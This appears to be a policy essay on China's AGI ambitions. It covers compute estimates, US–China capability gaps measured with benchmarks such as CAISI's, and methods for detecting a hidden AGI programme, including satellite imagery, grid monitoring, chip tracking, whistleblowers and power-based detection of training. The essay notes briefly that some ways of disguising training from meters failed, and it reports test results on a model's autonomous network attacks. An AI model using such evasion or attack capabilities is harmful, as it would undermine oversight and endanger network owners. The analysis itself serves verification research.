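In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considers four ways to interpret China's approach to AGI and concludes that it is a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of AI priorities, but China's AI community does not treat it as the main goal the way Silicon Valley does, and perhaps never will.

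Other specialists take clearer positions, but they disagree. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* traces the goal to a 2018 Politburo session under Xi Jinping, and finds AGI in local government initiatives from 2020 onwards. It also finds AGI-linked targets in the national "AI+" plan of August 2025. But *PLA Daily Translation*, a commentary on a Chinese military newspaper's article about AGI and war, describes the same plan as industrial policy that puts adoption first, and says most experts think China is not pursuing AGI.

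Beijing could be pursuing both widespread AI adoption and AGI. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) think China is ahead of the United States in spreading AI through its society and is also funding several routes to AGI. These include large language models, brain-inspired systems and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world. CSET's report *Wuhan's AI Development* goes further, describing the two countries as racing to build AGI, a goal it attributes to DeepSeek, other Chinese companies and the national government. The word "race" implies that Beijing would give up much else to get there first. Funding several lines of research shows interest in AGI, but not that level of commitment.

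The companies' aims are easier to establish. The journalist Thompson (2026) interviewed a dozen specialists for *How China Thinks About AI*, which cites a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting. At that meeting, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, expressed his commitment to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese firms take AGI more seriously than most people believe, though he called himself an outlier. In *Trump on superintelligence*, the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu, another leading developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* puts more weight on the other kinds of progress that Beijing's policy and the industry's constraints push developers towards.

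In November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the China specialist Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject from such an authoritative outlet. The article shows that people close to the leadership are discussing ideas many Americans assumed they ignored, but it did not call for slowing down and may not signal a change of policy.

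China might also pursue AGI in a form that American analysts fail to recognise. In ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Zilan Qian finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect human-level intelligence to come gradually, through robots and feedback from the physical world. Americans are more likely to expect software that rapidly improves itself. Qian suspects that each side's theory reflects the resources it has, since China is strong in manufacturing and short of chips. An intelligence service that looked only for a Chinese copy of OpenAI could therefore underrate work in robotics.

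Planners shouldn't rely heavily on any assessment of Beijing's intentions, because those intentions could change at a single meeting. Remler (2026) observes in *Red Lines* that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political room to refuse when the Party asks for its technology. If the leadership decided it wanted AGI, it could take over DeepSeek's project instead of starting its own, but it could not build the data centres as quickly.

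### Whether China has the means

Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of compute. An analyst can estimate how much a developer could put into one training run by multiplying four numbers:

training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × time in seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that the training run actually achieves. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and some break down. Suppose that a developer has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100 at the precision commonly used for training. It runs them at 40 percent utilisation for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

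100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations

For comparison, Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations.

Modest errors in the inputs compound. If the developer had only 70,000 chips and ran them at 25 percent for 60 days, the total would be about 9 × 10²⁵. With 150,000 chips at 45 percent for 150 days, it would be nearly ten times as much. An estimate of a Chinese training run should therefore be a range, usually a wide one.

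The number of chips is often the hardest input to estimate, though some can be inferred from large data centres. In *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, used satellite images to follow a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia from the first land clearing in October 2023. Its analysts judged that a building was operating when it was structurally complete and its cooling tower fans showed the coloured smears that moving objects leave in satellite images. Water vapour above the towers and cars parked outside were further evidence. The analysts then estimated the site's power from its cooling equipment, and its compute from company disclosures and the efficiency of the chips Huawei could get.

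Epoch AI puts Horinger at 81,000 "H100-equivalents", up from 19,000 in June 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains this unit, which lets analysts add up the computing power of different chips. They divide a chip's peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, so a chip half as fast counts as half an H100. Replacing 100,000 with 81,000 in the formula gives about 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days.

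In a separate comparison in November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. At equal utilisation, a training run that would take Horinger 100 days would take Colossus 2 about a week. The comparison covers single sites, but a developer could spread a training run over several.

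Satellite images also show more about electricity than about chips. Epoch AI estimates Horinger's power at 170 megawatts, assuming it uses Huawei's Ascend chips, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Its figures for Colossus 2, which uses Nvidia's newest and more efficient chips, imply less than half as much power per H100-equivalent. If Huawei's buildings secretly held such chips, the same cooling towers could be serving more than twice as much compute.

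Estimates of national chip production help rule out some surprises. Huawei's main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an AI processor. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as it gets domestically in 2028, it would produce about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

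Huawei's chips may also deliver less of their advertised speed. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training. At 20 percent utilisation instead of 40, Horinger would provide half as much usable computing power. Utilisation may be improving. Tech Buzz China, in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, examines the Chinese company Meituan's claim to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips.

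Foreign chips could change all these calculations. In January 2026 the United States began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The H200 is a more capable relative of the H100. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

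Chinese companies have also obtained chips outside China. On 31 May the Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued guidance (BIS, 2026) that companies headquartered in China need licences for advanced chips even when their data centres are abroad. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the loophole had been open for a year, that nobody knew how many chips companies had obtained through it, and that data centres could keep using the chips they already had.

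A company can also rent chips. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* argues that researchers have a reasonable idea of how many chips China makes and buys but not of how much compute it rents. Cloud providers do not publish the figure, and the author knows of none that gives it to the US government. If a laboratory owned 100,000 H100-equivalents in China and rented another 200,000 in Malaysia, an analyst who counted only the chips in China would underestimate its largest possible training run by a factor of three.

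A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. It requires licences for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The licence applications could give Washington its first good records of who rents what, provided that customers do not rent through shell companies, which they may have reason to do. According to unnamed sources in a November report by The Business Times, Moonshot, one of China's best developers, expects the interval between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to these data centres entirely. If so, a count of chips on Chinese soil would have missed much of the computing power Moonshot was using.

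Better algorithms can make the estimate misleading even if every number in it is right. If a laboratory finds a way to get the same result with a third of the operations, its 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations can do what previously took about 10²⁷. Outsiders would see no change in its chips or electricity bill. Nobody knows how many operations AGI requires either, so the formula can't rule out that China is able to build it.

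Compute also matters after training, for running the model. A country with 14 times as many chips can run roughly 14 times as many copies of the same model, which would be a large advantage if each copy did the work of a programmer. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) relies mainly on this argument to conclude that America's lead in total compute matters more than how the two countries' best models compare.

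### How far behind Chinese models are

Analysts usually express the gap between Chinese and American models in months. They give many models the same tests and combine each model's results into one score. The gap is the time between the release of a Chinese model and the release of the first American model that scored at least as well.

The US government's estimate comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests AI models. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. In January, Epoch AI used its own index to estimate that Chinese models had lagged US models by an average of seven months since 2023.

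CAISI borrowed its method from the statistics of school examinations. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task depends only on θ − δ, with a chance of one in two when they are equal. CAISI fitted these numbers to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then converted ability to a scale on which every extra 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. On a task that V4 had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

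Much depends on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own technical report, V4 was about level with American models only two months old. CAISI had committed itself to a set of tests before seeing the results, and the set included two that DeepSeek could not have trained on. The difference shows in the scores that CAISI published:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
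|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science, public) | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming, public) | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, semi-private) | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (programming, private) | 78% | 44% |

V4 was six or seven points behind on the public tests and more than 30 points behind on the others. Training on public questions could explain some of the difference between these gaps. Both models also scored close to full marks on the science test, which left little room for a gap to show. Neither explanation supports the view that the models were nearly equal.

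The same thing happened in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI then tested K3's hacking skills on 41 software flaws. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best American models managed it on 20 of the flaws on average. These tests were preliminary and covered only cyber skills, so they do not show how many months China is behind. Some estimates of the gap are well below CAISI's. Graylin's Asia Society essay, *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, puts it at two to three months.

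A gap in months is also a poor measure when the pace of progress changes. If American companies are now improving their models twice as fast as before, as METR's central estimate for Anthropic suggests, a Chinese company that stays eight months behind is falling further behind in ability.

CAISI's comparison covers only released models, and companies in both countries may have better ones that they haven't released. Suppose the best American internal model is five months ahead of the best released American one, and the best Chinese internal model is one month ahead of its released counterpart. The true gap would then be 12 months instead of eight. If a Chinese laboratory had stopped publishing to keep its progress secret, the true gap would be smaller than the comparison suggests.

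Testing may also get harder. CAISI could run V4 on chips it rented because DeepSeek had published the weights. *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (Fedasiuk, American Enterprise Institute, 2026) predicts that China's most powerful models will stop being freely downloadable. American testers would then have to use the developer's own service, if they were given access, and could not be sure they were testing its best model.

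Remler objects to measuring gaps at all, arguing that relative rankings encourage complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks, and don't show whether a Chinese model can do something dangerous. K3, for example, was well behind the American models on a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, reaching step 17 on average while they reached 28.5. Yet it completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended businesses without human help once it had a foothold in their networks.

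Remler's approach is more useful for a warning system. Relative position still matters for a first-mover advantage, but a follower's progress can be a misleading guide to its chances of taking the lead. Chinese developers have trained models on the outputs of better American ones, a practice called distillation, which helps them catch up more than it would help them overtake. CAISI (2026) judged in July that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was probably the best model with published weights when it came out, but that it too was behind the American frontier.

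### What DeepSeek R1 showed

The launch of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 is the best test so far of how Americans judge China's progress. Washington had trusted export controls to prevent such a model, but R1 performed about as well on mathematics and programming as o1, which OpenAI had previewed only four months earlier. DeepSeek also released the model's weights for free. On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, as investors wondered whether anyone would need so many chips.

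They were most alarmed by DeepSeek's report that it had spent about $5.6 million to train V3, the model on which it built R1. DeepSeek had explained in its technical report of December 2024 that this figure covered only the final training run, at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, and left out earlier research and experiments. The figure was correct for what it covered, but many people took it for the cost of the whole project.

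The formula for training compute makes V3 look less surprising. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about two months, a total of about 2.8 million chip-hours. At a third of 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, that comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a hundredth of the example with 100,000 chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the first American controls and sold it to China legally until the rules tightened in October 2023. An analyst who had done this calculation in 2024 would have known that a run of this size was well within a Chinese company's means, though the quality of the resulting model would still have been a surprise.

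Some Americans then overcorrected. In the spring of 2025, RAND's commentary on the compute gap predicted that China would probably match American models that year. In September CAISI found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost and security. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that the evaluation used 19 benchmarks and found the widest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity. In November Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking became the most capable Chinese model, but CAISI found that it also trailed the leading American models.

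CAISI's verdict on cost no longer held by April 2026, when it tested DeepSeek's V4 and found it cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had already risen nearly 1,000 percent between January 2025 and CAISI's first evaluation.

CSET concluded in 2025 that the United States and its allies had no reliable system for tracking China's AI progress. They were slow to build one. Remler found that the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models by June 2026, each of them weeks or months after the analysts had finished. Remler wants the department to publish each assessment within 72 hours of a model's release. That would be fast enough to steady a panicking market, but it would probably leave time only for standard tests.

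### Two earlier overestimates

R1 caught Washington underestimating a rival. The opposite mistake has also shaped American policy, and in two famous cases it had lasting consequences.

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable, since German scientists had discovered nuclear fission the previous year and Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. This was evidence of German interest and talent, but Allied scientists had little information about Germany's capacity to build a bomb. German officials decided in 1942 that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and they never built the huge plants needed to make its explosive material.

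In late 1944, American investigators captured German physicists' papers in Strasbourg and learned that Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb. The overestimate of Germany's progress had helped to create the American bomb, but the Manhattan Project, which by then employed more than 100,000 people, continued after the error was discovered. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left because the German threat had gone, but almost all of his colleagues stayed. In August 1945 the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, which had no prospect of building its own.

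The belief in a missile gap began after Sputnik, when American intelligence analysts had good reason to think that the Soviet Union could mass-produce long-range missiles. In 1958 they estimated that it could have 500 within a few years. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the idea by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Politicians and newspapers treated the estimate of what Moscow could build as a forecast of what it would build, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By September 1961 satellite photographs had brought the estimate down to between 10 and 25 missiles, and the true number was probably four.

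Kennedy's administration still expanded the American force, which eventually included 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In October 1961 it told the world how far behind the Soviet Union was. Historians disagree about how much this exposure influenced Khrushchev, but his wish to make up the difference cheaply was probably one reason he put missiles in Cuba the following year.

The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, had produced some of the highest estimates of the Soviet force. American AI companies have a similar interest today. The Wire China notes that they cite the danger of losing to China when they ask for new energy infrastructure, fewer state regulations and access to copyrighted data. Their warnings may still be true, but officials should seek evidence from sources with no stake in the conclusion.

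Satellites could settle the argument about missiles because launch sites are large and have only one purpose. At the Horinger data centers, satellites can show that the cooling fans are running, but not whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions.

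## Looking for a hidden AGI programme

Epoch AI could check its satellite images of Horinger against Huawei's disclosures about the site. A government that wanted to build AGI in secret would not provide such information. It might build a secret data centre, or use a well-known one for undisclosed work.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogues 28 ways governments could check whether other countries were obeying a ban on some kinds of AI research. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. Scher thinks that secret data centres would be the hardest problem for such a ban, and that the best tools for finding covert projects would probably be two old ones, intelligence gathering and whistleblowers.

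### What a secret programme would need

Suppose a secret programme wanted 100,000 H100s, the number in the earlier example of a training run. At roughly $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost $3 billion. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates their power draw at about 130 megawatts. The site would need a building, a heavy-duty power supply and, because nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, a large cooling plant. The programme would also need people who know how to train frontier models. Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of people worldwide have relevant skills.

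Each of these needs can leave evidence, but no single kind of evidence covers them all:

| Source | What it covers | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | Buildings, cooling plant, power lines | That a large data centre exists or is going up | Who uses it and for what |
| Thermal images | Waste heat | Whether a large site is running | Whether the heat comes from AI or another industry |
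| Grid data | Electricity | A large load that hardly varies between day and night | What the load is for, or any power the site generates itself |
| Chip supply records | Chips | How many chips a company bought | Where smuggled or resold chips went |
| Financial intelligence | Money | Large purchases, chip rentals, hiring, front companies | Spending inside a secret state budget, or technical progress |
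| Intercepted communications | Officials and researchers | Plans, orders and sometimes results | Conversations that the listeners cannot reach or decipher |
| Human sources and whistleblowers | People inside the project | What the project is for and how far it has got | Anything the source does not know or lies about |

Grid data are far more useful at home than abroad. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) calculates that even 16 H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American households. Utilities have found loads of that size before. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing electricity at some 4,000 sites, and Parshall estimates that each site used 20 to 40 kilowatts. The power company compared the electricity it sent out with what its customers' meters recorded, worked out where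 the difference was going, and cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

Parshall also calculates how many inspections it would take to catch someone who had split a training run of 10²⁶ operations among about 130 small sites in the United States. There are roughly 235,000 places where such a site could be. Inspectors who chose among them at random would need fewer than 3,000 visits a year to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one site within two years. The number is low because finding any one of the 130 sites is enough. If inspectors visit 2.3 percent of the candidates, the chance of missing every site is about 0.977¹³⁰, or 5 percent. For comparison, the US workplace-safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

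These figures depend on inspectors recognising every hidden site they enter and being able to trust the meters. The US government could come close to meeting those conditions if it were looking for a secret project on its own soil. It could not do so in China, where it has no right to inspect anything and the state controls the grid companies that keep the records.

Chips are easier to count from abroad because so few companies make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that open-source researchers have traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. But they had matched only 15 percent of the chips to specific buildings, partly because they had looked only for the largest sites.

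Smuggling makes the sales records less reliable. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. But a smuggled chip is weak evidence of a secret AGI programme, because ordinary Chinese companies also want chips they cannot buy legally.

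Researchers can reveal a secret project when they stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect intelligence agencies to watch a rival's AI researchers for similar changes in behaviour, and to investigate companies that might be fronts. A halt in publishing is harder to interpret today because AI companies often keep their methods secret for commercial reasons.

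### How large a hidden data centre could be

Koopmanschap and Barten offer the most useful public estimate. They conclude that outsiders can mostly find a data centre that nobody is trying to hide once it reaches about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts. Below that size, it looks increasingly like an ordinary commercial building. They cannot rule out that a government could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult.

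The figure of 10,000 rests on one piece of open research, a program that classifies whether a site is a data centre. In tests, it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts. It missed the only four small ones in the sample, all of which were much smaller than that. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this shows what one study could detect, not the smallest site that anyone could detect. Intelligence agencies have better images and can combine them with other sources.

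A site is recognisable mainly by its cooling equipment, so the detection limit depends on power and only indirectly on compute. A site that used as much power per unit of compute as Horinger would reach 10 megawatts with only about 4,800 H100-equivalents. Chinese chips need more electricity than American ones for the same computing power, so a secret programme that relied on them would be easier to find than an equally powerful one that used smuggled American chips.

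A site at the lower limit, with 10,000 H100-equivalents running at 40 percent utilisation, could still complete 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's executive order, in about 290 days. A site with 100,000 would need only 29 days. It would be somewhat larger than Horinger but have less than a tenth of the capacity of Colossus 2. A hidden programme of this size could not overtake the American companies through computing power alone, and would need better methods or stolen ones.

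The AI Futures Project has estimated how much compute China could hide if it and the United States agreed to control AI development, as in the project's scenario *Plan A*. According to a passage quoted in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This is an 80 percent interval, so the forecasters allow a one-in-five chance that the true share lies outside it. They also assume that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently.

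Those percentages of the 20.2 million chips in the current count come to between about 20,000 and 280,000 chips. The group's median estimate, 1.5 million H100-equivalents, is much larger because the scenario's deal comes later, when the world has many more chips. According to a reply to one of the comments, the median does not account for the chance that someone finds the project afterwards. The group describes its uncertainty as substantial and says its members had different intuitions.

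*Introducing Plan A*, a summary of the scenario, estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. Outside researchers have traced about 78 percent to an owner. Most of the difference arises because the deal would let both governments use the chipmakers' customer records and send inspectors. An American intelligence service working without China's consent would trace a share somewhere between those two figures.

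None of these estimates comes from a test against a government that was trying to hide a data centre. Epoch AI, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, warns that the many data centres below 100 megawatts might together hold a significant amount of AI compute, and that some are too obscure to appear in news reports or databases. This is a problem even in the United States, where building permits are public and researchers can freely take photographs.

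### Human sources and whistleblowers

Photographs and electricity readings can raise suspicion about a building, but finding out what it is for usually takes a human source. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published in March in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that AI will make such sources more valuable. It predicts that technical spying will become cheap, but that AI will also fill the world with noise and disinformation and may make electronic communications less secure.

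A whistleblower is a human source who comes forward without being recruited by a spy. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays people who report financial wrongdoing 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects. The SEC has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Because a Chinese engineer would risk much more than a job, Scher also suggests anonymous channels and a promise of asylum for the engineer and their family.

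In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) compare whistleblower programmes with five other ways of checking on AI development, including monitoring devices attached to chips. They find whistleblowing relatively simple and ready to use, whereas the devices still need a lot of research. But they can't say how well whistleblowing would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

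As a hypothetical example, if 500 people know about a project and each independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one will. With 50 people, the chance falls to 39 percent. It is also 39 percent with 500 people if fear of punishment cuts each person's chance to 0.1 percent. Relying on whistleblowers would therefore work best for detecting a large project in a country where people can speak without much fear, such as a project inside an American company.

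Rewards also attract liars. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a defector code-named Curveball told German intelligence that he had worked on mobile laboratories for biological weapons. American officials made his account, which he had invented, central to their public case for war. An agency that offered asylum and millions of dollars for news of a secret AGI project would need to check each story, for instance by comparing the site a source described with satellite images and chip records.

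### When there is little to find

A breakthrough in method could leave almost no physical evidence. Scher cites research finding that about half of the technical innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3, took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size in the world.

Small experiments are seldom enough, though, because many ideas that work on a few chips fail on thousands, and some of the most important ones help only at large scale. Someone with a promising method would eventually have to test it on a big cluster, which is easier to find than a small experiment. But if the cluster was in an ordinary commercial data centre, outsiders would see no new building and no unusual demand for power.

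A monitor with enough access could learn something about what such a data centre was doing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) show in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that a suitable power meter at the site can distinguish training a model from running a finished one (inference). They tested the method on a facility declared to be doing only inference. Most ways of disguising the training failed, and those that made detection harder also made the training slower or less effective. The meter became more likely to detect the training as the run went on.

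Monitoring power use would be less useful for detecting research done by AI. AI agents that read papers, plan experiments and write code are running inference, as a customer-service chatbot does. Their experiments also require some model training, but possibly not much. A company could therefore have thousands of these agents doing research in a data centre without much change in its power use.

Using AI to do research would also reduce the number of human sources. A secret project now needs both experts and compute, but Scher points out that it will need only compute once AI models are good enough at research. A project that once employed 500 people who might talk could then employ 50, or even five. Governments that want to use whistleblowers should therefore set up reporting channels and rewards soon, while many people still have to know about a secret project.

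A hidden programme would still leave some signs. Scher proposes testing models for gains in ability that known methods and compute do not explain, which requires access to the models. A company that moved chips from serving customers to research would have less to sell, so its sales might slow for no obvious reason. Both signs would probably come late. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* casts doubt on the common assumption that great powers will be able to recognise the critical threshold before a rival reaches superintelligence.

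### Why nuclear monitoring is easier

Nuclear inspectors can sample a plant's uranium and tell what the plant has been making from the share of the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium contains 0.7 percent, fuel for most power reactors 3 to 5 percent, and weapons-grade uranium about 90 percent. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that in a data centre no physical trace distinguishes a permitted computation from a forbidden one. For example, a chip that has been used to train a weapons model looks the same as one that has been used to recommend films.

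Nuclear inspectors also have a threshold for how much missing material is too much. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets it at 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, an amount that might be enough to make a bomb. Nobody knows the equivalent number of chips for AGI, and that number falls as methods improve. A finished model can also be copied, so seizing the chips that trained it would not necessarily eliminate the model.

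Tracking chips is the closest parallel to tracking uranium. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Governments could follow new chips from the manufacturers to their buyers, much as inspectors follow uranium from the enrichment plant. They could not easily trace the millions of chips already sold, and China's own chip factories would also have to let inspectors in.

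Nuclear monitoring has had serious failures too, even though inspectors can measure uranium. Before 1991 the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites but missed a large weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert that its intelligence services had identified as a secret reactor. Aarne and Petrie cite the Syrian case as an example of intelligence agencies finding what a state had not declared. They expect the agencies to do the same for AI, but consider it very difficult to prove conclusively that no government has a secret data centre.

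### What one alarm is worth

No source is certain, so officials will have to decide how much to believe a report. The following example and its numbers are invented.

Suppose that officials think there is a 5 percent chance that a rival has a hidden AGI programme. Their intelligence service has a 60 percent chance of raising an alarm if the programme exists, and a 10 percent chance of raising one if it does not. Now imagine 1,000 situations like this. In 50 of them there is a programme, and the service raises the alarm in 30. In the other 950 there is no programme, but it raises the alarm in 95. That makes 125 alarms, of which 30 are right:

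30 ÷ (30 + 95) = 24 percent

The alarm makes a hidden programme almost five times as likely as before, but the alarm is still probably false. The service stays silent in 875 of the 1,000 situations, and there is a programme in 20 of those. Silence therefore lowers the probability to about 2 percent, which is reassuring but falls well short of proving that there is no programme.

Even careful analysts can raise false alarms. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Repeated assessments also make a false alarm more likely. If the intelligence service in the example made an independent assessment every month, it would have a 72 percent chance of raising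 at least one false alarm in a year, even if the rival had no programme.

If a second, independent source with the same accuracy also raises an alarm, the probability of a hidden programme rises from 24 to 65 percent, and a third such alarm raises it to 92 percent. If the second source finds nothing, the probability falls from 24 to 12 percent. But two agencies that rely on the same defector have only one report between them, and officials who count it twice will put the probability at 65 percent when it is still 24 percent.

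The starting estimate matters as much as the alarm. An official who began at 20 percent would be at 60 percent after one alarm, while a colleague who began at 1 percent would be at 6 percent. They could read the same report, reason correctly and still disagree about whether the programme exists. Writing down their starting estimates before any alarm would help. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that the people who assess a rival's progress should be separate from those building American AGI, who might exaggerate the threat to justify going faster.

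If an alarm has a 24 percent chance of being right, it makes sense to look harder and to take precautions that would do little harm if it were false, such as tightening security at American laboratories. An attack or sabotage is harder to justify, because about three times out of four there would be no programme to stop. The best argument for acting anyway is that waiting might be fatal. AI Frontiers describes the pressure on a government that has no time to collect more evidence and believes its rival is about to gain permanent dominance. But the argument depends on the programme being both real and nearly finished. If half of all hidden programmes were nearly finished, the chance that this alarm had found one of them would be about 12 percent.

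Officials can learn less from the service about programmes that leave little trace. If the service was equally likely to raise an alarm whether or not AI-run research was going on in a commercial data centre, neither an alarm nor silence would change the officials' estimate of 5 percent.

### The costs of watching

Searching for a secret programme can make a rival more afraid. A spy who breaks into a laboratory's network to read its files can often delete or corrupt them too, and the people who discover the break-in can't be sure which was intended. Mapping a data centre's power lines helps an analyst estimate its compute, but it would also help a saboteur. AI Frontiers points out that little separates watching a rival's progress towards superintelligence from stealing its secrets to get there first.

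Even spying meant to reassure can harm diplomacy. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2, a type of spy plane whose photographs had helped cast doubt on the missile gap. Two weeks later a Paris summit between Khrushchev and Western leaders collapsed over the incident.

The two governments later came to accept some of this. Scher notes that arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 allowed each side to use national technical means (its own satellites and other tools for watching from outside) and forbade the other to interfere with them. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, which Hastings-Woodhouse offers as a model for AI, the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested ways of using seismic measurements to check the size of each other's underground nuclear tests.

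Monitoring that both countries agree to can also help the country being watched. If China truthfully said that it was using a large data centre only to serve customers, a power meter that both sides trusted could support that claim, and Washington would have less reason to break into the network to check. But monitoring can expose the models, data and code that companies most want to protect. Baker and colleagues therefore focus on methods that keep this information confidential, though they conclude that it will probably be possible to circumvent the devices needed for this until much more research has been done.

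Monitoring can also fail to deter. In the simple model that Parshall uses, a government cheats if

probability of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

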